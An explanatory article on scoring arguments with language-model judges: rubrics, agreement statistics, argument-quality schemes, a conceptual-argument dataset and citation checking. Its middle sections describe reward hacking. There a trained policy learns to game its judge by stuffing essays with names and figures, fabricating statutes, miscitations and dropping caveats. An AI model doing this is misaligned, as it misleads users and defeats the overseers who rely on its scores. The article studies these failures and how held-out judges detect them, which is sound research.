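# Scoring AI arguments on separate axes, and how language model judges are gamed

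## Language models as judges of arguments

A language model judge is a large language model that receives a text and some criteria and returns a score, a label or a preference. Developers call using a model this way "LLM-as-a-judge". The text is usually another model's work, such as an answer to a medical question, a legal opinion, or an essay for or against a policy. Arguments are hard to grade with a single score because persuasive prose can be fluent and well ordered but wrong in several places, and the score doesn't show where. One remedy is to use a rubric, a written set of criteria with scales and weights, to score different aspects of the argument on separate axes.

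### What a judge receives and returns

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) represents judging by a language model as E ← P(x ⊕ C). Here x is the text under evaluation, C is the context (mostly a prompt template containing the instructions), ⊕ joins the two, P is the language model, and E is the resulting evaluation. The same formula could describe other uses of a language model. The judge generates its verdict as it would any other text, and small changes to the wording of C can change the verdict.

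In the simplest form of judging, the judge scores one text, for example from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a typical template, which requires step-by-step reasoning and then one integer from 1 to 10 "for helpfulness, accuracy, and clarity". The template doesn't specify how to weigh the three qualities against each other, so the judge has to decide.

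A judge can also compare two texts and name the better one, or declare a tie. Gu and colleagues report that models and humans agree more closely on comparisons than on scores. But comparing every pair takes 45 comparisons for ten essays and 4,950 for a hundred. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the first systematic study of language models as judges, covers both this drawback and the weaknesses of single scores, which can miss small differences between two texts and tend to shift when the judge model changes. One can still turn scores into preferences by checking which text scored higher.

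The third form is a checklist of criteria, each a single statement that the judge marks yes or no. According to Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, yes/no answers are easy to add up but coarse, free-text critiques are expressive but hard to turn into a number, and scales with a written description for each level fall in between.

Any of these forms can include a reference answer for the judge to compare against. Zheng and colleagues tested the effect by having GPT-4 grade answers to ten mathematics questions, twice each with the order of the answers swapped. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as right in 14 of 20 trials without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one. The gap arises because a judge without a reference has to work out what is true as well as compare the answers, which also applies to models newer than GPT-4.

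### Why people use judges, and where

Much of what people ask language models to write, such as an essay on housing policy, can't be checked by a program the way a sum or a piece of code can. Older automatic metrics counted the words that a text shared with a reference answer, which works badly when many quite different essays could be good. Human graders can judge such writing, but they are slow and expensive. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 expert votes and found that GPT-4 agreed with the humans more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. That result did much to make using language models as judges respectable.

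Each verdict costs very little by comparison. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run on 402 prompts, each with about seven yes/no criteria, in which the judge calls for 50 training steps cost about $12.

By 2026 language model judges were scoring work that professionals used to grade. *BenGER* (2026) uses a judge to score legal reasoning in German law on ten dimensions, from the correctness of the result to terminology, and checks it against several human graders on a subset of the cases. For *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of practical legal work, three legal experts graded a sample of answers, and the benchmark's makers then chose the judge model whose scores tracked the experts' most closely. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) tests judges on students' mathematical solutions, where partial credit depends on a missing step. *SurveyEval* (2025) uses judges to score AI-written surveys of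 academic literature and gives them a human-written survey on the same topic as an anchor, on the ground that scoring from a rubric alone is often too lenient about argumentative rigour and evidence.

The other large use is training. Developers use the judge's verdicts to train a model to produce some answers more often than others. If the judge wrongly favors an answer, the model learns to produce more like it, whereas the same mistake on a leaderboard misplaces a model by a rank or two.

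### One passage, three faults

An argument has a claim, which is what the writer wants the reader to accept; premises, the reasons for accepting it; evidence, which backs the premises; and replies to objections. Theorists of argument have made much finer divisions, but these four parts are enough to see what can go wrong in the following passage, which is invented, as is the study in it:

> The city should put a bus lane on every main road. Hartley's 2019 study found that the lane on Mill Road cut bus journey times by 30 per cent. Some shopkeepers worry that customers will stay away once the parking is gone. But shopkeepers have been part of this city's life for centuries, and nobody values them more than the people who ride the bus. Bus lanes plainly make travel faster for everyone, and the city has no good reason to wait.

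The claim is in the first sentence. The main premise is that bus lanes speed up travel, and Hartley's study is the evidence for it. Now suppose that Hartley timed buses but not cars, on one road for six weeks, and found a 13 per cent cut in journey times in the morning peak only. The 30 per cent figure was the rise in the share of passengers who said they were satisfied.

The first fault is in citation accuracy, the degree to which sources exist and support the claims the writer cites them for. Hartley's study exists and is on the right subject, but it doesn't support the figure.

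The second fault is evasion, which means appearing to respond to a question or objection that the argument should answer, without answering it. The shopkeepers are worried about parking and trade, but in the next sentence the writer speaks warmly of them without addressing either. A writer doesn't have to answer every possible objection, so a grader has to decide which ones need an answer. This one does because the writer raised it herself.

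The last sentence overclaims, which means it states a conclusion more strongly, broadly or certainly than the evidence supports. It uses "everyone" when the evidence covers only buses on one road, and "plainly" when there are only six weeks of timings.

One of these faults can be corrected without correcting the others. Changing 30 to 13 makes the citation accurate but leaves the conclusion as inflated as before. Rewriting the ending as "Mill Road is a reason to try a lane on Station Road too" removes the overclaiming, but the false figure remains. A judge that sees only the passage can catch the evasion and most of the overclaiming, but it needs Hartley's study to catch the miscitation, however carefully the rubric is worded.

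Real systems produce the same faults. *HARVE* (2026), a study of how reward models go wrong, lists tricks that win undeserved scores for answers in professional domains. They include made-up cases and statutes, real citations that don't support the point, and the removal of proper legal caveats. Another is a strong answer to a related question instead of the one asked, which is similar to evasion.

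### Seven out of ten

Suppose a judge gives the bus-lane passage 7 out of 10. That grade is plausible, and a checklist of ten yes/no criteria can produce it exactly. The passage meets seven of them because it has a clear claim, gives a reason, cites a source, mentions an objection, stays on the subject, puts its points in a sensible order and has no grammatical errors. It fails the other three because the source doesn't support the figure, the objection isn't answered and the conclusion goes beyond the evidence. *RubricArmor* (2026) combines such verdicts by the simplest rule, the fraction of criteria satisfied, which gives the passage 0.7.

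Another passage is clumsy, badly ordered and ungrammatical, but its citation is accurate, it gives the shopkeepers a real reply, and its conclusion is modest. It also scores 0.7, so a reader who sees only the two grades would think the passages were equally good.

An aggregate score is a single number that combines several axes or criteria, and it depends on how they are weighted. If the three criteria of substance count three points each and the other seven count one each, the bus-lane passage drops to 7 points out of 16, or 0.44, and the clumsy one rises to 13 out of 16, or 0.81. These scores change because the rubric-writer has changed their opinion about which criteria matter most, while the judge's verdicts stay the same.

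Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the general version of this sum. Criteria with positive weights describe things a response should have, and their weight is added to the total when the judge finds them. Criteria with negative weights describe faults, and the size of their weight is added when the judge doesn't find them. Dividing the total by the sum of all the weights, ignoring signs, gives a score between 0 and 1. A text with no citations therefore gets full marks for "does not cite an invented source". Wolfe, in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, calls this explicit aggregation. The alternative is to give the judge the whole rubric, including the weights, and ask for one overall score, which avoids tuning the arithmetic but gives up control over it.

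Separate axes help only to the extent that the judge scores each one independently. Human raters often let a good overall impression raise every score, which is called the halo effect. Model judges have their own biases, such as giving longer texts higher scores.

### Two ways of optimising a score

Once a score exists, people try to raise it. The two common ways of doing so both involve a policy, which is the model that people use the judge's scores to select outputs from or to train.

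The easy way to optimize against a judge is best-of-n sampling. The policy writes n drafts of the bus-lane passage, say sixteen, the judge scores them all, and the highest-scoring draft is the output. The policy itself doesn't change, but selection still exploits the judge's mistakes, because the highest-scoring draft is likely both to be better than average and to have gained more than average from the judge's errors.

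Reinforcement learning does change the policy. The policy writes several drafts for a prompt, the judge scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make drafts like the high-scoring ones more probable and drafts like the low-scoring ones less so. The cycle repeats with new prompts, often for hundreds of steps, each starting from the updated policy. If the judge mistakenly rewards something in the drafts, the policy learns to do it habitually, including on prompts that the judge never saw.

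Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared best-of-n sampling with reinforcement learning by how far each moved the policy's output from its starting point. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. Choosing the best of 1,000 drafts gave a distance of about 6 units, and choosing from 60,000 increased it only to about 10. Reinforcement learning moved the output much further because its steps build on one another.

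In both cases the score is what Gao and colleagues would call a proxy, meaning that it gets optimised in place of the quality it is meant to track. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) define the proxy gap as the true value of an output minus its proxy reward. They point out that a model judge compounds the problem because the target becomes one model's approximation of what humans value, including that model's blind spots.

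Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward while the quality it stands for stays the same or falls. If the judge cannot open Hartley's study and passes the citation criterion whenever a name, a year and a number appear together, a policy under training will learn by trial and error to fill its essays with names, years and numbers. It can learn this without intending to exploit the judge.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies such that the proxy ranks the first higher and the true reward ranks the second higher. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, all of equal value to the owner. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, the proxy ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, while the owner would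 prefer the two clean rooms. This definition requires a reversal in ranking, whereas the looser one in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) also covers neglect of anything unmeasured. An essay whose score rises while its reasoning gets no stronger therefore counts as a hack only under the looser definition.

To detect when a policy is gaming its judge, researchers need a second judge that the policy was not trained against. Gao and colleagues used a larger reward model as a stand-in for human judgement, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and optimised against the imitations. As optimisation continued, the larger model's scores rose at first and later fell. Mahmoud and colleagues use a panel of three strong judges from different companies, kept out of training, which apply the training judge's rubric to the same responses. They describe the panel as a stronger reference, not as the truth. Human raters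 can also serve as the second judge.

### How to measure agreement

Whether the check is a panel or a person, it comes down to asking how often two raters agree, and the raw percentage flatters them. Say that two raters each mark 100 arguments pass or fail on overclaiming, with these results:

| | Rater B: pass | Rater B: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: pass | 60 | 10 |
| Rater A: fail | 10 | 20 |

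The two raters agree on 80 of 100 texts. But each passes 70% of the texts, and two raters who passed texts at random at that rate would both pass 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of them and both fail 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so they would agree on 58% by chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), which here is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52. The raters achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no better than chance, and negative values are worse than chance. Under Landis and Koch's widely used labels, a kappa from 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate". *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how consistently doctors classify shoulder fractures, uses those labels but describes them as arbitrary.

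An 80% agreement rate between two raters is hard to interpret without their pass rates. If both raters pass half the texts, chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.60. If both pass 90%, chance agreement is 0.82 and kappa is about −0.11, which means they agree slightly less often than they would by chance. Such high pass rates are common in checklists, where most responses satisfy most items.

Cohen's kappa in this form requires two raters who have both graded every text. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of raters and missing grades. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the table above it is 0.53, almost the same as kappa. Its main advantage is on graded scales, where it can count a large disagreement as worse than a small one. On a ten-point scale, plain kappa treats 6 versus 7 and 2 versus 9 as equal disagreements, while alpha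 with squared differences counts the first as 1 and the second as 49.

Neither coefficient measures whether the raters are right. Two raters who both accept Hartley's 30 per cent figure without checking it will agree perfectly about the citation.

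## What theory and human ratings say argument quality consists of

Kappa and alpha measure whether raters agree, but someone first has to decide what they are rating. The philosopher Trudy Govier's textbook *A Practical Study of Argument*, first published in 1985, gives three conditions for a good argument. Its premises must be acceptable, meaning the audience has good reason to believe them. They must be relevant, so that their truth would count in favor of the conclusion. And they must give adequate grounds, so that someone who accepted them would have enough reason to accept the conclusion.

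These conditions overlap. Premises that have no bearing on a conclusion can't be adequate grounds for it, so an argument that fails on relevance also fails on grounds, and only six of the eight combinations of pass and fail can occur. An argument can still pass on relevance and fail on grounds. For example, six weeks of bus timings on Mill Road are relevant to whether every main road in the city needs a bus lane, but they aren't enough to justify that conclusion.

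Because of this overlap, an argument can lose two points for one fault. If each condition is worth one point, an argument with true but irrelevant premises gets one out of three, while an argument with true, relevant but insufficient premises gets two. Even a perfect judge's scores for relevance and grounds would tend to rise and fall together, so a correlation between axes isn't proof of a halo effect.

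### Fifteen dimensions

Two of the faults in the bus-lane passage violate Govier's conditions. The false 30 per cent figure makes a premise unacceptable, and the leap to "everyone" lacks adequate grounds. The failure to answer the shopkeepers is harder to place, because the three conditions cover the premises and the conclusion but not the other side of the debate.

*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a review of 103 datasets of rated arguments, reports that researchers who want a wider scheme mostly use one that Henning Wachsmuth and colleagues published in 2017. One of its 15 dimensions is overall quality, and the other 14 fall under logic, rhetoric and dialectic (the study of how arguments resolve disagreements).

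| | Main dimension | Subdimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Cogency | Local acceptability (the premises are worth believing); local relevance (they bear on the conclusion); local sufficiency (they support it well enough) |
| Rhetoric | Effectiveness in persuading the audience | Clarity; credibility of the author; appropriateness of the language; emotional appeal; arrangement |
| Dialectic | Reasonableness, or contribution to settling the issue | Global acceptability (the audience accepts the argument as one worth putting forward); global relevance (it helps to resolve the issue); global sufficiency (it deals adequately with counterarguments) |

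The logical subdimensions are Govier's conditions with different names. "Local" refers to the single argument and "global" to the discussion it belongs to, so the shopkeepers come under global sufficiency. Citation accuracy has no separate dimension. A miscited study lowers local acceptability, but only if the rater discovers the error.

The same wording can also raise an argument's score on one dimension and lower it on another. "Bus lanes plainly make travel faster for everyone" is an overclaim, which lowers the passage's sufficiency. But it may well persuade more readers than "Mill Road is a reason to try a lane on Station Road too", which would raise the passage's effectiveness.

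### What happened when people rated them

Wachsmuth's team tried the scheme on 320 posts from online debate portals, 20 on each of 16 controversial topics. Three experts from the team scored every post they considered an argument from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on each dimension. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (Wachsmuth and Werner, 2020) reports that Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality. This means the experts disagreed about emotional appeal 74% as much as they would have by chance, and about overall quality 49% as much.

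Raters agreed most on the overall score, which is awkward for the idea of separate axes because one might expect more agreement on narrower questions. One possible reason is that raters notice the same fault but count it under different dimensions, a difference that disappears in a single overall score.

The scores also depend on length. Wachsmuth and Werner trained simple statistical models to predict the experts' average scores from surface features of the text. On overall quality, a model given only measures of length had an error of 0.36 points, compared with 0.45 for always guessing the average. It also did slightly better than a model given every feature they tried. Wachsmuth and Werner take this as a sign of bias in the corpus, although good arguments may need some length. Anyone who uses such ratings to check a model judge for length bias is comparing it with scores that have the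 same problem.

The experts also differed in how far their scores were from the majority score. One expert was further from it than the statistical model was on five of the 15 dimensions, even though the majority score included that expert's own votes.

Lauscher, Ng and colleagues (2020), in *Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic*, tried to make the task easier. Their GAQCorpus has nearly 5,300 texts of 70 to 200 words from question-and-answer forums, debate forums and restaurant reviews, whose star rating serves as the claim. They ran 13 pilot studies with trained linguists and crowd workers. The linguists had trouble telling the 15 dimensions apart, so the team kept only cogency, effectiveness, reasonableness and overall quality, and turned the subdimensions into questions for raters to consider when giving those four scores. They also moved from three levels to five, which didn't reduce agreement.

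To test the new guidelines, Lauscher and colleagues had crowd workers rate 200 of the arguments that Wachsmuth's experts had scored. Alpha between the crowd's average and the experts' was 0.46 to 0.55, depending on the dimension. In an earlier crowd study that used the original dimensions, it was 0.13 to 0.43. Simplifying the rubric seems to have helped, most of all on reasonableness, where alpha rose from 0.13 to 0.48.

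These figures compare averages of ten votes, which smooth out individual differences. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* computed alpha between individual raters on 538 texts from GAQCorpus and found only 0.18 to 0.27 among the linguists and 0.15 to 0.17 among the crowd workers. Agreement also varied by type of text. Alpha between the linguists' average and the crowd's was 0.42 to 0.53 on forum answers but only 0.11 to 0.21 on debate posts. Three linguists gave effectiveness scores of 1, 5 and 2 to one post that defended censorship because otherwise "Our Leader's beliefs could be challenged", which may have been irony.

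Raters can compare two arguments without agreeing on what a score of 3 means. Webis (2020), a German research group, collected 42,000 such comparisons of 1,271 arguments on 20 topics for its Webis-ArgQuality-20 corpus. Raters marked one argument as better or declared a tie, and a statistical model turned the results into scores for logical, rhetorical, dialectical and overall quality. The scores are in standard deviations above or below the mean, so they only rank the arguments against each other, and even the top one could be poor.

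### Grading critiques instead of conclusions

Web debate posts are mostly short and casual. Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld, Chi Nguyen and colleagues have built a dataset of harder material from philosophy, decision theory, politics and AI safety, described in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026). They call these questions "conceptual", meaning that they have no accessible ground truth and no accepted method for settling them, but people can make progress on them by arguing.

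The dataset is based on the premise that arguments are easier to grade than conclusions, especially when the grader can see what the argument responds to. Nobody can say with authority whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory. But suppose Alice defends it and Bob makes two objections. The first is that in cases like the trolley problem, our intuitions seem to depend on more than consequences. The second is that the theory has trouble with infinite amounts of good. Utilitarians and their opponents can agree that the first objection is more central, the second is harder to dispute, and the second becomes nearly irrelevant if Alice has limited her claim to finite cases. Cooper and colleagues note that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, but that both sides often accept that particular arguments are important.

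Each item therefore consists of a position, which can be anything from a sentence to a long essay, and a critique that tries to refute it. The version in the paper has 951 critiques of 442 positions. The positions come from books, blogs, magazines, students' coursework and other sources. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. Human raters score every critique from 0 to 1 on seven criteria.

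| Criterion | What the score measures | A ruling on a hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much of the position would fall if the claims under attack were false | If a position infers a 75% chance of Z from independent 50% chances of X and of Y, an attack on X alone scores about 1/3 |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes the claims it attacks | "Most philosophers disagree" scores 0 |
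| Correctness | What proportion of the critique is true | A critique that makes only true but irrelevant points can score 1 |
| Clarity | How well a reader can pin down the meaning after some effort | A dense but rigorous proof generally scores 1 |
| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing | A bad argument doesn't count as dead weight, but an empty remark about "nuanced complexities" does |
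| Single issue | Whether the critique makes one independent point or several | Two points that are both needed to refute one argument count as one |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered | A perfect refutation in unclear, error-ridden prose might get 0.5 |

A high score isn't always good. A dead weight score of 1 means the whole critique is padding, and "single issue" describes a critique without praising it. Some of the criteria also depend on each other by definition, as Govier's conditions do. For example, a critique with no correctness always has no strength.

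One position in the dataset is a supposed derivation of an "ought" from an "is". Its first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Its second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and the conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three raters gave this critique 1.00 for centrality and clarity but 0.00 to 0.10 for strength, because the premise only reports what she believes. Another critique opens with the same sentence but locates the hidden "ought" in the second premise, which implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The raters gave it 1.00 for strength and at least 0.95 overall.

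Strength and centrality proved hard to separate. One critique of approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, is that it forces voters to think strategically. One rater gave this critique 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, and another gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products are close, at 0.34 and 0.32, and both raters gave it 0.35 overall. The critique is central but only partly successful if its target is the claim that approval voting is a good system, and less central but successful if its target is the narrower claim that voters needn't be strategic. Cooper and colleagues tell raters to get the product right, since it estimates how much of the position the critique refutes, and they compare raters only on the product.

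Their main measure of the distance between two sets of ratings is a weighted sum of absolute differences:

0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (strength × centrality) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

Each term is the difference between the two raters on that score. If the reference rater scores clarity below 0.5, only overall and clarity count, each weighted one half, because the other scores mean little for an unintelligible critique. The two raters of the approval-voting critique are about 0.01 apart on this measure. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reuses the measure to test models as raters on 747 human-written critiques with complete reference ratings.

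Rating a critique takes at least several minutes and sometimes over half an hour, according to *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available (AI for AI safety/AI for philosophy)*, the group's first announcement. Cooper rated nearly everything, and colleagues also rated part of it without seeing her scores. When two raters differ widely, they discuss why. Either may then add a revised rating with a reason, and the dataset keeps the original.

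For a closer check, four people rated the same 52 critiques and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven to eight hours discussing their disagreements in meetings, with instructions to change a score only for reasons about the argument itself. The six raters' average distances from the final average rating ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. In one case, the raters largely agreed on how strong a critique was but disagreed about whether its conclusion was correct, as the dataset's premise predicts.

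The premise works less well when a position rests on one contested belief and the critique simply denies it, since the rater then has to take a side. The choice of texts is also a weakness. A judge could do well by recognizing the style, because model-written critiques are disproportionately weak and the team's own long critiques are almost always strong. The raters couldn't see who had written a critique but could often guess.

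The dataset has since grown to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. In August 2026, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) made it available on request as LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because human ratings are noisy, Cooper and colleagues expect even an ideal rater to score about 85, and their best models still scored well below that. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* uses the ratings to train a judge.

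### Whether there is a right answer

Low agreement has led some researchers to doubt that a single correct rating exists. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* argues that several valid ratings of one argument can exist, and that averaging them erases minority views. "Perspectivist" researchers keep each rater's scores and treat the differences as information about people. This is difficult with the available data, because only 24 of the 103 datasets include individual ratings, and many of the raters are students or researchers in computing and linguistics. The makers of three datasets also dropped raters who disagreed with the others, which inflates agreement.

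The review also compares three groups who rated the same 304 arguments from Wachsmuth's corpus. On overall quality, alpha was 0.44 among experts, 0.23 among students, 0.14 among crowd workers and 0.12 across all three groups together. A judge that matches one group of humans can be useless as a stand-in for another. A model that perfectly reproduced the experts' average would still miss the students' average by 0.69 points, on a scale where the largest possible miss is 2, and its predictions would be close to random. It would do better with the crowd workers, missing their average by 0.43 points and following the general trend.

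But alpha doesn't show whether raters disagreed because of taste, a careless mistake or an ambiguous text, and the review doesn't try to separate these causes. Because even the experts who designed the taxonomy agreed so little, the review infers that much of the disagreement is subjective.

Cooper's ratings show that some of the disagreement among raters is error. Before she saw anyone else's scores on the 52 critiques, she rechecked most of her own while consulting ratings from the best model judges. Her average distance from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. No colleague was pressing her to conform, so the change most likely came from reading more carefully the second time. The later discussions are weaker evidence, because six people with similar interests may converge for social reasons, whatever their instructions.

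Another reply to the perspectivists is that some failures are less subjective than others. *Argument Quality Assessment in the Age of Instruction-Following Large Language Models* (Wachsmuth, Lapesa and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "maximal" quality, what an argument should ideally be, from "minimal" quality, what it must at least achieve or avoid. Avoiding fallacies is part of minimal quality. People plausibly agree more readily on whether an argument commits a definite error than on whether it is excellent.

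There is little evidence for this at the level of broad dimensions. The perspectivist review mentions the view that reasonableness is less subjective than effectiveness, and Wachsmuth's experts agreed more on reasonableness (alpha 0.44) than on effectiveness (0.31). But the crowd workers' alpha was only 0.11 on both, and the linguists who rated GAQCorpus agreed slightly more on effectiveness.

Raters agree more on narrower questions. Cooper and colleagues found that large disagreements about correctness were easy to resolve, and usually arose because someone had estimated the share of true claims by eye and got it wrong. Raters could usually explain the difference between strength scores of 0.01 and 0.10, but in the middle of the scale they occasionally could not explain differences of less than 0.3. Only three large disagreements remained after the meetings. In one, the raters found each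 other's readings of the text implausible. Another was about whether a person born without legs is any freer than one whose legs were removed by their government, and the overall ratings of that critique ranged from 0.35 to 0.78. The third was about whether a position's author had already taken the objection into account.

Whether a score can be right or wrong depends on the axis. Hartley's study either reported a 30 per cent cut in journey times or it didn't, so a rater can be mistaken about that. But readers may differ in how moving they find the tribute to the shopkeepers, and an average score hides those differences. If a rubric includes emotional appeal at all, it should name the audience and keep the spread of scores.

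### Building a rubric

The work on these corpora suggests that a rubric writer should first choose the axes, keeping them few enough for raters to tell apart. Lauscher and colleagues cut 15 axes to four for this reason. Cooper and colleagues kept strength and centrality separate because the split helped raters think, but they compare only the product of the two scores. For the bus-lane passage, three axes would cover the faults: whether the source supports the figure, whether the objection gets a reply, and whether the conclusion stays within the evidence. The writer must also decide whether one fault may lower the score on two axes.

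Each axis needs a unit to score, which can be a single claim, an answer to one objection, or the whole text. Citation accuracy is best scored one citation at a time, while the fit between evidence and conclusion has to be scored on the whole passage. The choice of unit can change the score a great deal. Under Cooper and colleagues' rubric, a critique with nine bad arguments and one good one generally gets the same product of strength and centrality as the good one would alone, because that product measures how much of the position the critique undermines. But its correctness score is very low, because that score covers everything in the text.

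A rubric also needs anchors, which describe what earns a given score. Without them, each rater invents their own. In Cooper and colleagues' rubric, clarity is 1 when the reader can easily tell what the critique is arguing, 0.8 when it is mostly understandable but has real ambiguities, 0.5 when only the general direction is clear, and 0 when it is nearly impossible to understand. Rulings on awkward cases matter as much as the levels. For example, if a position has two plausible readings, raters give most weight to the one under which the critique does worse. Very fine scales may not help in the middle range, where raters sometimes can't explain small differences.

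A pilot tests whether the anchors work. Several people should rate the same texts independently, without knowing who wrote them, and keep their first scores even if they later change their minds. The texts should range from good to bad and include some that are likely to be hard to score, such as the ironic defense of censorship.

The last step is to revise the rubric where the raters disagreed, based on why they disagreed. If they estimated a proportion by eye, they should count instead. If they read the text differently, they may need more of its context, or a rule for ambiguous cases. If they counted the same fault under different axes, the axes should be merged. A disagreement about values or intuitions should stay in the data, because a rule that removed it would only impose the rubric-writer's view. Suppose two raters disagree about whether the bus-lane passage answers the shopkeepers,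 because one of them counted any friendly mention as an answer. The anchor can then specify that a reply must address the lost parking or the lost trade, and the raters can try again on new passages.

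## How citation accuracy is checked against sources

Raters who disagree about the 30 per cent figure in the bus-lane passage can open Hartley's study and look. Because citation accuracy has an outside record, researchers have been able to turn the checking into a procedure that programs can mostly carry out. It covers four questions:

1. Does the source exist?
2. Does it contain what the writer attributes to it?
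3. Does it support the whole claim or only part of it?
4. Does every claim that needs a source have one?

Hartley's study exists, but the 30 per cent cut in journey times isn't in it. If the writer changed the sentence to "cut bus journey times by 13 per cent all day", the figure would match the study, but the study would support only part of the claim, because Hartley found the cut in the morning peak. The sentence "Bus lanes plainly make travel faster for everyone" has no source.

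A claim can also have support in a source other than the one cited. *Prompt matters*, a study of chatbots' answers about a urological disease, has a separate category for links that lead to a different source that still contains the information.

### From a text to a list of verdicts

The checker starts by splitting the text into claims. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) treats each sentence as one claim because there is no clear linguistic definition of a claim, although "Cats and dogs are common pets" arguably contains two. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to extract the statements, and merges any that report the same fact from the same page. The benchmark has 100 research tasks for deep research agents, which search the web in many steps and write long reports with citations.

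Next, the checker decides which claims need a source. Liu and colleagues require one for every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, requires fewer citations. Its judge accepts transitions, restatements of the question and summaries of already cited claims without them.

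Each claim then needs pairing with its citations. Liu and colleagues count only citations in the same sentence as the claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, apply a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, because language models often cite that way. In a three-sentence paragraph with one citation at the end, the first two sentences have no source under Liu's rule, but under Onweller's the cited page has to support all three.

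Finally, a program fetches each source, and a person or a model judges how well it supports the claim. Liu and colleagues' annotators had three options:

- Full support means that the source backs everything in the claim.
- Partial support means that it backs some of the claim, but the rest is missing from the source or contradicts it.
- No support means that it backs none of the claim.

The test for full support is whether an ordinary listener would accept the claim with "According to this page" in front of it.

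Automated checks often give only a yes-or-no verdict, and they differ in what they accept. Onweller and colleagues' judge fails a claim if the source contradicts it, omits it or leaves it uncertain. Under *DEEPRUBRIC*'s prompt for judging citations, the source needs to support only some key points of the statement. A citation of Hartley's study would fail the strict test but could pass the lenient one, because the study reports that the bus lane cut journey times.

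### Precision and recall

Citation recall is the share of claims needing a source that are fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claims. Liu and colleagues count a citation that only partly supports its claim towards precision if the claim's citations together fully support the claim and no single citation does.

The following invented report has ten claims, all of which need a source, and eight citations.

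| Claim | Citations | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mill Road's bus lane opened in 2018. | Council minutes | Full support |
| 2. It cut bus journey times by 30 per cent. | Hartley's study | Partial support (the cut was 13 per cent) |
| 3. The share of satisfied passengers rose by 30 per cent. | Hartley's study | Full support |
| 4. Bus use rose and car traffic fell. | Bus company's figures; traffic count | Partial support from each, full support together |
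| 5. The lane replaced 40 parking spaces. | Council plan | Full support |
| 6. Shops on the road lost no trade. | Newspaper article | No support (the article is about parking fines) |
| 7. The lane cost £200,000. | Paywalled report | The checker can't open it and enters "no support" |
| 8–10. Three claims about other cities | None | No source to check |

The citations fully support claims 1, 3, 4 and 5, so recall is 4/10, or 40%. The single citations on claims 1, 3 and 5 and both citations on claim 4 count towards precision, so precision is 5/8, or 62.5%. Liu and colleagues also combine the two numbers in a harmonic mean, F1, which here is 2 × 0.625 × 0.40 / (0.625 + 0.40), or about 0.49.

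It is easy to raise either precision or recall alone. If the writer deletes the citations on claims 2, 6 and 7 but keeps the claims, precision rises to 100% and recall stays at 40%. If she attaches all seven sources to every claim, recall can't fall, but precision drops to 5 out of 70, or 7%, unless some of the extra citations help support their claims.

Some benchmarks check whether a report's citations are accurate but not whether all its claims are cited. Du and colleagues measure citation accuracy, which is a form of precision, and the average number of supported citations per task. An agent could add fifty uncited claims to a well-cited report without lowering either figure.

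### How often citations fail

Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of four AI search engines in early 2023 and had 34 trained crowd workers check the answers. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences (recall), and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence (precision). Precision was lowest on essay questions from an Oxford college's entrance exam, at 67.8%, and next lowest on debate topics, at 70.3%. Recall on the essay questions was only 44.3%, which Liu and colleagues attributed to the lack of web pages that answer such questions directly. Those queries are the closest in the study to argumentative writing.

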